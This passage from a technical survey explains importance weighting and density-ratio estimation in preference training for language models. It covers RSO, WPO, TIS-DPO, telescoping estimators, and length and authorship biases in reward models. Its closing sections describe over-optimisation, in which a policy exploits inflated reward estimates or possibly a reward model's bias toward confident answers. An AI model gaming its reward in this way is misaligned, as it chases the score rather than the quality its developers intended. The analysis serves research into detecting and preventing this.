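Importance weighting weights each training example by a density ratio, so developers can reuse responses they already have. This works well when the two distributions in the ratio are close, but with long responses, a handful of examples can get nearly all the weight.

### Weighting the reference model's responses

Let f(y) be any quantity that depends on the response, such as its chance of approval or its training loss. Its average under p+ is

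```
E_p+[f(y)] = sum over y of p+(y|x) × f(y)
           = sum over y of pi_ref(y|x) × [p+(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)] × f(y)
           = E_ref[weight(y) × f(y)],   with weight(y) = p+(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)
```

The second line multiplies and divides by pi_ref, so pi_ref must be positive wherever p+ is. In the running example the weights are 0.6 for A, 1.17 for B and 1.75 for C, and the weighted average approval is

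```
0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3  +  0.3 × 1.17 × 0.583  +  0.2 × 1.75 × 0.875  =  0.60
```

This is the approval rate of a policy equal to p+, computed without sampling from p+. If f is the fine-tuning loss, -log pi_theta(y|x), then by the same identity, weighted fine-tuning on reference responses has the same optimum as ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses.

The identity also applies to rewards in general. The optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective is pi_ref × exp(r/beta)/Z, so exp(r/beta)/Z is the importance weight for estimating expectations under that policy with samples from pi_ref. Fine-tuning on these samples, weighted by exp(r/beta), therefore targets the same policy as RLHF. When r = beta × log(p+/pi_ref), the weight is the density ratio p+/pi_ref and Z is 1.

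Weighted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can still produce different policies when the model has limited capacity, because weighted fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence from the optimal policy and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence. Leaving the normalising constant Z out of the weights also gives more influence to prompts where Z is large.

### Effective sample size

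Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of unweighted samples that would give an equally precise average:

```
effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)
```

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight dominates. In the example, the weights average 1 and their mean square is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.17² + 0.2 × 1.75² = 1.20. The effective sample size is therefore 1/1.20, or 83%, of n, so 1,000 reference responses are equivalent to about 830 draws from p+.

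Long responses can greatly reduce this efficiency, because a response's weight is the product of its token weights. Suppose each of 200 tokens has an independent weight with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.05 (a standard deviation of about 22%). The mean square for the whole response is then 1.05^200, or about 17,300, so the effective sample size is only 0.006% of the actual one. A dataset of 100,000 responses would have an effective size of about six. Even at 14 tokens, the effective size is only about half the actual one. The weight of a preference pair is the product of the weights of two independently drawn responses, so the effective fraction for pairs is the square of the fraction for single responses.

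The collapse doesn't happen if p+ is the reference conditioned on approval. The weight and its mean square are then at most 1/alpha, so at least a share alpha of the samples remains effective at any length. A ratio between two language models, such as pi_theta/pi_ref, has no such useful limit. Making the policy more selective also reduces the effective share. At beta = 0.1, the weights in the example are the tenth powers of the density ratios, and the effective share falls to 21% because the Cs get almost all the weight.

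### Clipping, flattening and other compromises

Developers can make the weights more equal if they accept some bias. The table shows the effect in the running example, with the weights rescaled to average 1.

| Weights | A | B | C | Effective share | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1.75 | 83% | 0.60 |
| Clipped at 1.2, before rescaling | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 90% | 0.57 |
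| Raised to the power 0.5, before rescaling | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.32 | 95% | 0.55 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. It under-represents exactly those responses that the target distribution favours most.

Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues describe it as trading bias against variance by moving between uniform and full weights. Raising a weight exp(r/beta) to the power eta is the same as replacing beta with beta/eta, so the square root in the table leads to the policy for beta = 2.

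Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights rather than by the number of samples. This cancels unknown constants such as Z, but it pulls the estimate towards the unweighted average when there are few samples. In the example, the estimate averages 0.50 with one sample and 0.55 with two, and approaches 0.60 as the number of samples grows.

Another option is to weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product of the ratios. In the 200-token case, every position then keeps 95% of its samples. But a token's ratio corrects only the choice of that token. The text before it still occurs as often as it did under the model that generated it, even if the target model would hardly ever have produced it.

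In preference training, importance weights have three main uses:

| Purpose | Samples come from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Move from reference to preferred responses | pi_ref | p+/pi_ref |
| Correct data that other models wrote | mu, the distribution of those models | pi_ref/mu or pi_theta/mu |
| Correct data from an earlier version of the policy | pi_old | pi_theta/pi_old |

### Rejection sampling towards the optimal policy

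A random filter can do the work of a weight, by keeping each response with a probability proportional to its weight. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, built a method called RSO on this idea:

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on human comparisons and derive a reward r from it.
2. Draw 64 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned reference model.
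3. Visit the candidates and accept each with probability exp((r - r_max)/beta), where r_max is the highest reward among those not yet accepted. Stop at eight.
4. Pair the accepted responses, label the pairs with the ranking model, and train on them with a DPO-type loss.

With enough candidates, the survivors follow the optimal policy for r. With the log-ratio rewards of the running example and beta = 1, the acceptance probabilities are 0.34 for A, 0.67 for B and 1 for C. Of 1,000 responses, about 171 As, 200 Bs and 200 Cs survive, matching the proportions in p+. The 57% of responses that survive is less than the 83% effective share under weighting, but the survivors can be used without weights.

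In practice the sampling is approximate. The highest reward comes from only 64 candidates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues drew these at a reduced temperature and from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so they weren't ordinary samples from the reference. Beta was 0.5 in the filter, but the corresponding constant in the loss was 0.05, so the pairs come from a much less selective policy than the one the loss targets.

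DPO's target ratio doesn't depend on where the responses came from. Any source that covers all possible responses leads to the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can fit it, though the source does affect how precisely a finite dataset determines each part of the policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they justify the filter by saying that a maximum-likelihood estimate of the optimal policy requires pairs sampled from that policy.

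The table compares the sources of pairs, each tested with the same DPO loss. It gives the share of comparisons in which PaLM 2-L judged the trained model's output better than the dataset's reference text.

| Source of pairs | Summaries, 770M | Dialogue, 770M | Summaries, 11B | Dialogue, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human comparisons | 67.7 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 52.8 |
| Fresh reference samples | 69.0 | 39.6 | 85.7 | 66.8 |
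| Fresh samples after rejection | 71.9 | 41.0 | 86.0 | 70.3 |

On dialogue, the fresh samples raised the smaller model's win rate by 15.6 points, and the rejection step added another 1.4. The fresh pairs also carried new labels from the ranking model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the responses came from. On summaries, the smaller model gained more from the rejection step than from the fresh samples.

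The filter's advantage was larger in human evaluation. Raters choosing the best of three summaries preferred the model trained with rejection sampling 48% of the time, the one trained on the original comparisons 21%, and the one trained on unfiltered fresh samples 10%. On dialogue, the shares were 31%, 15% and 22%. On the automatic measure, however, a simpler method did nearly as well. Training on all 64 candidates, ranked in a knockout tournament, gave a 71.1% win rate on summaries, compared with 71.9% for training on eight filtered candidates.

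### Preference data that other models wrote

If other models wrote the responses, the weight pi_ref/mu corrects for the difference between their distribution, mu, and pi_ref. In the earlier example, the source produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the weights are 0.625, 3 and 2. Applying these weights to the approved responses and normalizing changes their distribution from (0.62, 0.15, 0.23) back to p+. The effective sample size is 62% of the labelled data. The weights are hard to compute in practice because public datasets rarely record mu, and UltraFeedback mixes responses from many models.

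The case for weighting is less direct for DPO, since an ideal DPO run doesn't need the correction. Real runs, however, depend on the source of the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats DPO as a projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express. If the policy can't express the true reward, the result is unreliable and sensitive to the distribution of the data, so the weights determine which errors the model makes.

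Weighted preference optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, proposed for this situation, gives more influence to pairs that the current policy might have written. It multiplies the DPO loss for a pair by the weights of both responses. Each weight starts from the response's average log-probability per token:

```
weight(y) = exp( (1/m) × sum over t of log[ pi_theta(y_t|x, y_<t) / s_t ] )
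```

Here m is the number of tokens and s_t is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at position t. That sum is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy, so dividing by it should give the policy's own responses weights near 1, whether the policy is confident or not. The adjustment is imperfect. If the policy always chose between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, its own long responses would get weights of about 0.88. Training treats the weights as constants when computing gradients.

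Averaging over tokens strongly flattens the weights. For a 200-token response, it is equivalent to raising the product of the token probabilities to the power 0.005. The more basic problem is that the weight lacks a denominator, the source's probability of the response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that weighting by the policy's probability alone is correct only if the source gave every response the same probability.

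In the running example, responses from the source already appear in proportion to mu, so weighting them by pi_ref gives A, B and C shares of 89%, 7% and 4%. The unweighted shares of 80%, 10% and 10% were closer to the intended 50%, 30% and 20%. WPO is better understood as a rule that favours high-probability text than as importance sampling.

The rule improved results in Zhou and colleagues' own tests. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five training runs.

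| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO on UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO on data with fresh samples | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO on data with fresh samples | 42.0 | 45.8 |

Weighting the old data gained 4 to 6 points, while plain DPO on new data gained 16 to 17. The new data had other advantages, since GPT-4-turbo wrote one of the responses to each prompt and supplied the labels. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that weighted old data don't work as well as data from the policy itself.

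They also found that the losing responses matter more than the winning ones. Weighting each pair only by how likely the policy is to write the losing response worked about as well as the full method, while using only the winning response usually did worse than DPO. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of text the policy would never write has little effect on what it does write.

Ackermann and colleagues later found less support for WPO. They compared it with DPO in six combinations of model and task, using a large reward model as judge. WPO scored higher in three and lower in three, and five of the six combinations were run only once. However, the responses they used came from the starting model, so the gap that WPO is meant to bridge was smaller. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO, like DPO, can also make both responses in a pair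 less likely, because it keeps DPO's relative margin.

### Samples from an earlier policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy often trains on responses that it generated a few updates earlier. Weighting each whole response by its ratio pi_theta/pi_old corrects for this exactly. PPO instead uses a ratio for each token, and its objective removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

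The same drift affects offline training, where the data stay fixed while pi_theta moves away from pi_ref. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the DPO loss by

```
[pi_theta(y_w|x) / pi_ref(y_w|x)] × [pi_theta(y_l|x) / pi_ref(y_l|x)]
```

Unlike WPO's weight, this one has the right denominator, as long as the reference wrote both responses. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs with the same labelling, if the two policies cover the same responses. They cap the weight to limit its variance, which breaks the guarantee. (Their printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and a constant, which would set a floor. A cap needs the minimum.)

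The motivation for the weighting is that DPO restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset, which works like a true KL penalty only while the policy stays near the reference. In a toy problem with four actions, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction of DPO's restraint with that of the true KL gradient. At low beta the two could point in opposite directions, but the weighted version stayed aligned with the true gradient. They report that the method reduces the loss of quality late in training, especially with weak regularisation.

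The weight may also limit the collapse in likelihood seen under DPO, even if the weighted average is a poor estimate. If every token in two 200-token responses becomes 1% less likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.018, and the pair almost stops affecting the policy.

Ackermann and colleagues apply the same weight to the reward model rather than the policy. Their method periodically retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted towards the current policy, to keep it accurate as the policy changes without collecting new labels. The human choice probabilities cancel in the weight because people judge a given pair the same way whichever policy generated it.

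On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds of this gave a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three runs. But the language-model experiments used weights raised to the power 0.001. A pair that had become e^100 times less likely would lose only about 10% of its weight, so the old comparisons counted almost equally.

An ablation also suggests that much of the improvement came from another change, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. This alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% in a single run. Retraining the reward model raised it further, to 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. A run that retrained with exactly equal weights would show how much the weights contribute. The consistency proof applies to full weights, and its error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

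### Weighting individual tokens

A good answer can contain poor passages, but DPO pushes up the probability of all its tokens alike. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each token by an estimated reward. It defines an ideal dataset in which every next token has the same expected reward, and uses the weights to correct the real data towards that dataset rather than towards p+ or the current policy.

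The token reward is a log-ratio between two contrasting models, one inclined to good responses and one to bad, as in Dr. SoW. Liu, Bai and colleagues clip it to the range -0.5 to 1.5. Each token in the preferred response is weighted by the exponential of this value, which lies between 0.61 and 4.48. For tokens in the rejected response, the value is negated first, so the weight lies between 0.22 and 1.65. The weight multiplies the token's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model inside the DPO loss.

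The name "importance weight" is slightly misleading. In the derivation, the importance weight from the real data to the ideal data is one over the ratio. Solving for the reward inverts that weight, so tokens with high estimated rewards count for more in training, although the ideal dataset contains fewer of them.

The contrasting models can be one model given opposite prompts, two models fine-tuned separately on winning and losing responses, or two DPO models, one of them trained with the labels reversed. The table shows the share of Llama 2 7B's responses to adversarial prompts that a safety classifier judged safe.

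| Method | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | Trained on Anthropic's dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Best other baseline | 79.8 | 71.2 |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO models | 96.7 | 92.6 |

The best version didn't lower helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts. The gains are large, but they depend on the quality of the weights, and the best version needs two extra DPO runs before the main one. Opposite prompts had little effect on data from other sources but worked better on responses the model had written itself.

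With all weights equal, the share of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF was 74.9%, close to DPO's. With random weights it fell to 21%, but Liu, Bai and colleagues say they drew these weights from between -0.5 and 1.5. If so, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction on those tokens, which makes the control harsher than it looks. Shuffling the estimated weights among tokens would be a fairer test of whether the method assigns them to the right tokens.

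### When fresh samples are the better remedy

Importance weighting can only reweight responses that are in the sample. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models give every response a positive probability, so the identity always holds in theory. A finite sample can still miss responses that are common under the target policy. Suppose the target policy should give an excellent answer 10% of the time, but the reference policy gives it once in a million. The answer's weight is then 100,000. A sample of 100,000 responses from the reference policy has about a 90% chance of not containing the answer, in which case the estimate leaves out a tenth of the target distribution. If the answer appears once, it has about as much weight as all the other responses combined.

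Fresh samples from the current policy avoid this problem because their weights are all 1. But they need new labels, so they suit tasks with a reliable reward model or an automatic check. Weighting is a better option when labels are expensive and the policy has changed only a little. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO and WPO, which use only stored pairs, did better than online training when there were few comparisons and worse when there were many.

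Fresh samples from the policy aren't always better than other models' responses either. A weak policy may rarely write a good answer, however many samples we draw. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, training on the policy's own samples helped Llama 3 but was slightly worse than training on UltraFeedback for Mistral, and mixing them with GPT-4-turbo's responses worked best for both models. Weighting everything towards the current policy would reduce the influence of the answers that a stronger model adds.

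The choice of pairs from fresh samples matters too. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared training on the best and worst of six responses with training on two chosen at random. In several cases DPO did better with the random pairs, even though the best-and-worst pairs had clearer labels.

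## Checking the estimate and finding what went wrong

A ratio estimator can finish training with a low loss and still be badly wrong. The easiest checks use data that developers already have, so they come first. Some failures appear only after a policy has trained on the ratio, and finding them requires new responses and usually new labels.

### The average over reference samples

As noted earlier, a correct estimate of p+/pi_ref averages one over responses from pi_ref. In the running example:

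```
0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1.17 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.00
```

If an estimator gave C a ratio of 3 instead of 1.75, the average over reference samples would be 1.25 instead of 1. With 1,000 reference samples, the true ratio's average has a standard error of about 0.014, so sampling error can't explain 1.25. If the training data has four times as many numerator samples as denominator samples, an average near 4 suggests that someone forgot the class-size correction.

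The samples have to come from the distribution in the denominator. The ratio p+/p- averages 1 over rejected responses, but 2.03 over responses from pi_ref. The average should also be 1 for each prompt separately. In the earlier case of easy and hard prompts, pooling would hide the error because the averages of 1.8 and 0.2 would combine to 1.

The meaning of a wrong average depends on the training loss. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, note that the logistic loss recovers the ratio at the right scale if the model can represent it, while some other classification losses recover it only up to a constant. A wrong average after logistic training therefore points to a real fault. A reward model trained on pairs has an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the check applies only after developers set that constant.

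Passing this check proves little on its own. Ratios of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3 for A, B and C also average one, although they rank the responses backwards. A stronger version uses any measurable feature f of a response:

```
E_ref[ratio × f] = E_p+[f]
```

Suppose again that A, B and C are 10, 20 and 30 words long. Preferred responses average 20.5 words, and so do reference responses weighted by the true ratio. Weighting the reference responses by the backwards ratio instead gives an average of 13.6 words. Developers can make the same comparison with the number of headings, the share of refusals or anything else they can count. If the estimate is pi_theta/pi_ref, its average over reference responses is one by construction, so only comparing features such as length is informative.

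For long responses, a sample average can fall below one even when the estimate is perfect. In the earlier 200-token case, where the ratio's mean square was 17,300, most samples of 1,000 responses would have an average below one even then, because rare responses with huge ratios contribute much of the true average.

### Calibration, ranking, length and seeds

The next checks need labelled responses to prompts that the estimator never saw in training. To check calibration, developers group these responses by estimated ratio and count how many in each group came from the numerator. With equal class sizes, 75% of the responses with an estimated ratio of 3 should be numerator samples. If only 60% are, their true ratio is about 1.5. Overconfident estimators usually make high ratios too high and low ratios too low, and multiplying every log-ratio by a constant below one often corrects most of the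 error.

Ranking accuracy is the more familiar measure, but the highest achievable score depends on the task. In the running example, even the exact ratio separates p+ from p- with an AUC of only 0.735, because accepted and rejected responses overlap. An AUC close to 1 on subjective labels is a warning sign, since annotators disagree.

Accuracy also doesn't measure scale. Cubing every ratio doesn't change the ranking, but it has the same effect on the policy as dividing beta by three. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two reward models can agree on the order of every pair and still produce different policies.

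Developers should then plot the log-ratios against response length. If errors on different tokens are independent, the log-ratios of responses four times as long have about twice the spread. A spread that grows in proportion to length suggests a small error repeated at every token. For p+/pi_ref estimated from single labels, a ratio above 1/alpha is an error at any length. When a few long responses have most of the total weight, the effective sample size drops sharply, as described earlier.

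The correlation between reward and length is a useful summary of length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. The paper's method for removing length bias lowered the correlation only to 0.468, the best result among the methods compared.

The relevant form of this correlation is the one within prompts, because a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. When they pooled all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correction left the four newer models favouring shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

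The last check is to train the estimator with several random seeds and compare the log-ratios of the same responses. If one run gives a response a ratio of 2 and another gives it 17, the data don't determine that ratio. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, since every run can learn the same wrong rule.

### When the two distributions barely overlap

A classifier can separate two sets of responses almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio of their densities badly. Suppose the true log-ratio for a preferred response is 20. A classifier that outputs 20 has a logistic loss of about 0.000000002 on that response, and one that outputs 10 has a loss of about 0.00005. This difference hardly affects training, but the second classifier underestimates the ratio by a factor of 22,000.

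Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). One test used two bell-shaped distributions with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had a single adjustable number and could represent the true ratio exactly, but its best fit to 10,000 samples was far from that ratio. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

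Text easily reaches a divergence of 20 nats, because 0.1 nats per token adds up to that over 200 tokens. But the risk depends on the choice of ratio. If annotators label responses from pi_ref, the divergence of p+ from pi_ref can't exceed log(1/alpha), or 0.69 nats when alpha is 0.5. The problem can arise with ratios such as p+/p- and expert/policy, especially when different models wrote the two sets. Takahashi and colleagues say they divide by a mixture that contains p+ to avoid this kind of divergence.

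The usual symptom is nearly perfect held-out accuracy with an average ratio close to zero over samples from the denominator. That average should be one, but the responses that would raise it are so rare under the denominator that the sample contains none of them.

### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to replace one easy classification task with several harder ones. They build a chain of intermediate distributions from p_0, the numerator, to p_m, the denominator, and estimate the ratio of each neighbouring pair:

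```
p_0/p_m = (p_0/p_1) × (p_1/p_2) × ... × (p_(m-1)/p_m)
```

Intermediate distributions could split a log-ratio of 40 into eight log-ratios of 5, each small enough to estimate. For continuous data, an intermediate sample is a weighted blend of one sample from each of the two original distributions. For discrete data, it takes some positions from one sample and the rest from the other. The classifiers that estimate the smaller log-ratios share most of one network and train together on the average of their logistic losses.

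On the bell-shaped distributions, telescoping with 100 samples beat a single classifier with 100,000. On a 320-dimensional problem, it stayed accurate at 80 nats, whereas single classifiers failed beyond about 20. Telescoping requires m classification tasks instead of one, samples for every intermediate distribution, and a search over the number and spacing of steps. In a test on handwritten digits, anything from 5 to 30 steps gave similar results. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) describes a later version that avoids choosing the number of steps by taking it to infinity.

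Telescoping can fail because each classifier trains only on its two neighbouring distributions, while multiplying their ratios requires all of them to be accurate on the same response. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives a one-dimensional example with four classifiers, each accurate on its own training data, whose product is wrong on samples from the distributions at either end. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared a network. Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to tell all the distributions apart, and estimate the log-ratio as the difference between two of its outputs. This works if the intermediate distributions overlap with both ends.

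Rhodes and colleagues considered language a promising application, but there appears to be no published work that uses telescoping to estimate preference rewards for language models. The closest method is in *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025), which trains a discriminator on partly masked text from a teacher and a student model and uses its log-ratios as the student's reward. That method copies a teacher rather than learning preferences, and it doesn't multiply a chain of ratios as telescoping does.

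One obstacle is making intermediate responses. Joining the first half of one answer to the second half of another leaves a visible seam, which a classifier could learn to detect. For most preference data, it is simpler to avoid the gap by having one model write both sets of responses or by estimating a ratio with an upper limit.

### Length, formatting and authorship as shortcuts

When a classifier separates the sets too easily, it is often using differences other than quality. A direct test is to train a second classifier on surface features alone, with the same training and held-out prompts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists usable features: length in characters, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt. The features should also include the name of the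 model that wrote each response, where known.

If the surface classifier has an AUC of 0.72 and the full one 0.74, the full classifier may have learned little beyond surface features, but the similar AUCs don't prove it. With the lengths used above, length alone has the same AUC as the exact ratio, 0.735, because the better responses in the example happen to be longer. To find out what the estimator responds to, developers have to change the surface features of responses without changing their content.

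Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. These were explicit models, not ratio estimators, but they learned from the same kinds of preference data. For school mathematics problems, the researchers compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words and with a version of the correct one padded to 477 words. The oldest model was at chance when choosing between the incorrect solution and the unpadded correct one, but it usually chose the padded one over the incorrect one. Several newer models, whose training data had been curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short incorrect solution to a long correct one.

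Hedging had a large effect as well. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

To study authorship, Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with a panel of others. All five rewards correlated with this measure. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy could therefore gain some reward by sounding like a particular model.

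The researchers tried to fix this by finding the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates, say, padded answers from concise ones, and removing it. For the oldest model, this cut the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which they count as no meaningful loss because it is within their 5-point margin. The method didn't work for authorship or for the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. It can also remove useful information. For one model, fully removing the directions for stated confidence cut the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing half as much did no harm.

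For models that score steps in mathematics, *CoLD* (2025) instead trains a separate module to predict the part of the score that comes from wordiness, then removes that part and adds a length penalty. Both remedies risk discarding quality that happens to come with length. Collecting pairs of similar length from a single author avoids that risk but requires new data.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

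As in the Mistral runs described earlier, the gap between chosen and rejected responses can widen while the chosen ones become less likely. Developers will miss this if they plot only the gap, so they should track the two log-probabilities separately.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain the fall by writing every loss in one form. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. Each update moves the model along d_w × s_w - d_l × s_l, and the loss determines only the weights d_w and d_l. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

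```
winner:   d_w × |s_w|² - d_l × (s_w · s_l)
loser:    d_w × (s_w · s_l) - d_l × |s_l|²
```

The dot product s_w · s_l is usually positive, because two answers to one prompt share words and structure. Pushing the loser down therefore drags the winner down with it. Writing rho for the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the winner holds steady or rises while the loser holds steady or falls only if

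```
rho × |s_l|/|s_w|  ≤  d_w/d_l  ≤  (1/rho) × |s_l|/|s_w|
```

Suppose rho is 0.8 and the loser's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the winner's. Then d_w/d_l has to lie between 1.2 and 1.88. DPO always gives the two responses equal weights, so its ratio is 1 and both responses become less likely. If the gradients were equally long, the range would be 0.8 to 1.25, which includes 1, so DPO would work.

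If a loss scores each response by its own density ratio, a fall in the winner's probability can stop as training continues. In the logistic version of DIL, both weights start at 0.5, so in this example the winner's probability falls at first, as it does under DPO. By the time pi_theta/pi_ref is 0.9 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser, the winner's weight is 1.58 times the loser's, and the winner's probability has stopped falling, assuming the gradients haven't changed.

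Chen, Wu and colleagues found that ratio-based losses often lowered the probability of the losing response without also lowering that of the winning one, and did so more often than DPO. But a ratio-based loss doesn't guarantee this pattern, and DDRO could fail to produce it on Pythia-2.8B. They also count BPO among the losses that treat the two responses separately, but BPO in its ordinary form depends only on the single ratio R, so it weights the two responses equally, as DPO does.

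Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that d_w/d_l stays near |s_l|/|s_w|, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it multiplies the winner's gradient by 1.22 and the loser's by 0.82. This moves the winner's change from -0.20 to +0.24, but the gap between the two responses grows about 28% more slowly. The updates also no longer follow the gradient of the original loss, so training may not end at the policy that DPO's theory predicts.

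On Mistral-7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 and DDRO's from 16.5 to 36.3. The uncalibrated DDRO run had scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks, so calibration seems to have fixed runs that had failed. Models trained with five other losses already averaged about 36, and calibration changed their averages by at most 0.4 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.5 points. Calibration increased training time on Mistral only slightly, from about 11 hours to 11.4.

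A drop in a chosen response's probability isn't always a problem, since the best policy may produce some common chosen responses less often. The density ratio pi_theta/pi_ref helps distinguish harmless drops from harmful ones. If the pairs came from pi_ref, the ratio should average one over chosen and rejected responses together. An average of 0.2 on held-out pairs means much of the policy's probability has probably moved to responses outside the data, and developers should sample from the policy to see what those responses are.

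### Over-optimisation

Training a policy on an estimated ratio moves it towards responses with high estimates, including those whose estimates are too high. These errors are most likely where there were no data to correct them.

Suppose the running example also has a response D, which the reference produces once in 1,000 samples. Annotators would always reject D, but it isn't in the labelled data. The estimator gives D a ratio of 20 and is right about A, B and C. The table shows the optimal policy for the estimated log-ratio.

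| beta | Share of D | Average approval | Average approval without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The estimated reward rises all the way down the table. Held-out ranking accuracy is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a test set of 1,000 reference responses contains D about once. If developers capped the ratio at 1/alpha, which is 2 here, D's share at beta = 0.25 would be only 0.6%.

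Developers can forecast part of this before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) expresses the best possible gain in reward as a covariance under the base model, so it can be estimated from that model's samples alone. If r is the estimated reward and w = exp(r/beta)/Z is the importance weight, the gain in a trusted score g is the covariance of g and w over the base model's responses. Plotting this gain against the KL divergence for several values of beta shows where the trusted score should stop improving. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing D, and the predicted approval at beta = 0.5 would then be 0.69 instead of 0.52.

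Lamparth and colleagues show that fixing one known error in an explicit reward can expose another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading reward model with length penalties of different strengths, using four seeds for each. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty caused both. The experiment doesn't settle whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's bias toward confident answers, because a length penalty would discourage hedging even without that bias.

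They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can guarantee that such a fix will work, even if the test set includes the true reward. Their proof constructs four reference policies with identical test results. After training, the fix works without side effects for one policy, works but strengthens another bias for a second, and makes the true reward worse for at least one of the other two. None of the 30 published bias corrections they reviewed came with enough reported evidence to rule out the bad outcomes.

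There is less evidence on implicit rewards. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO overestimates responses outside the training data because its loss is more sensitive to the probability of the rejected response than to that of the preferred one. The paper simulates 100 possible responses arranged on a line. When the training pairs covered all responses evenly, DPO made much larger updates than a PPO-like method to responses the policy rarely produced. The two methods behaved similarly when the pairs came from the policy itself.

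That supports using fresh samples, but the explanation is doubtful. DPO's two weights are equal when measured by log-probability, so the imbalance depends on the choice of units. The theory also assumes that gradients for different responses are nearly unrelated, but Chen, Wu and colleagues usually measured a positive correlation between the gradients of winning and losing responses. As described earlier, implicit rewards also generalise less well to new wording, which is another reason to expect errors away from the data.

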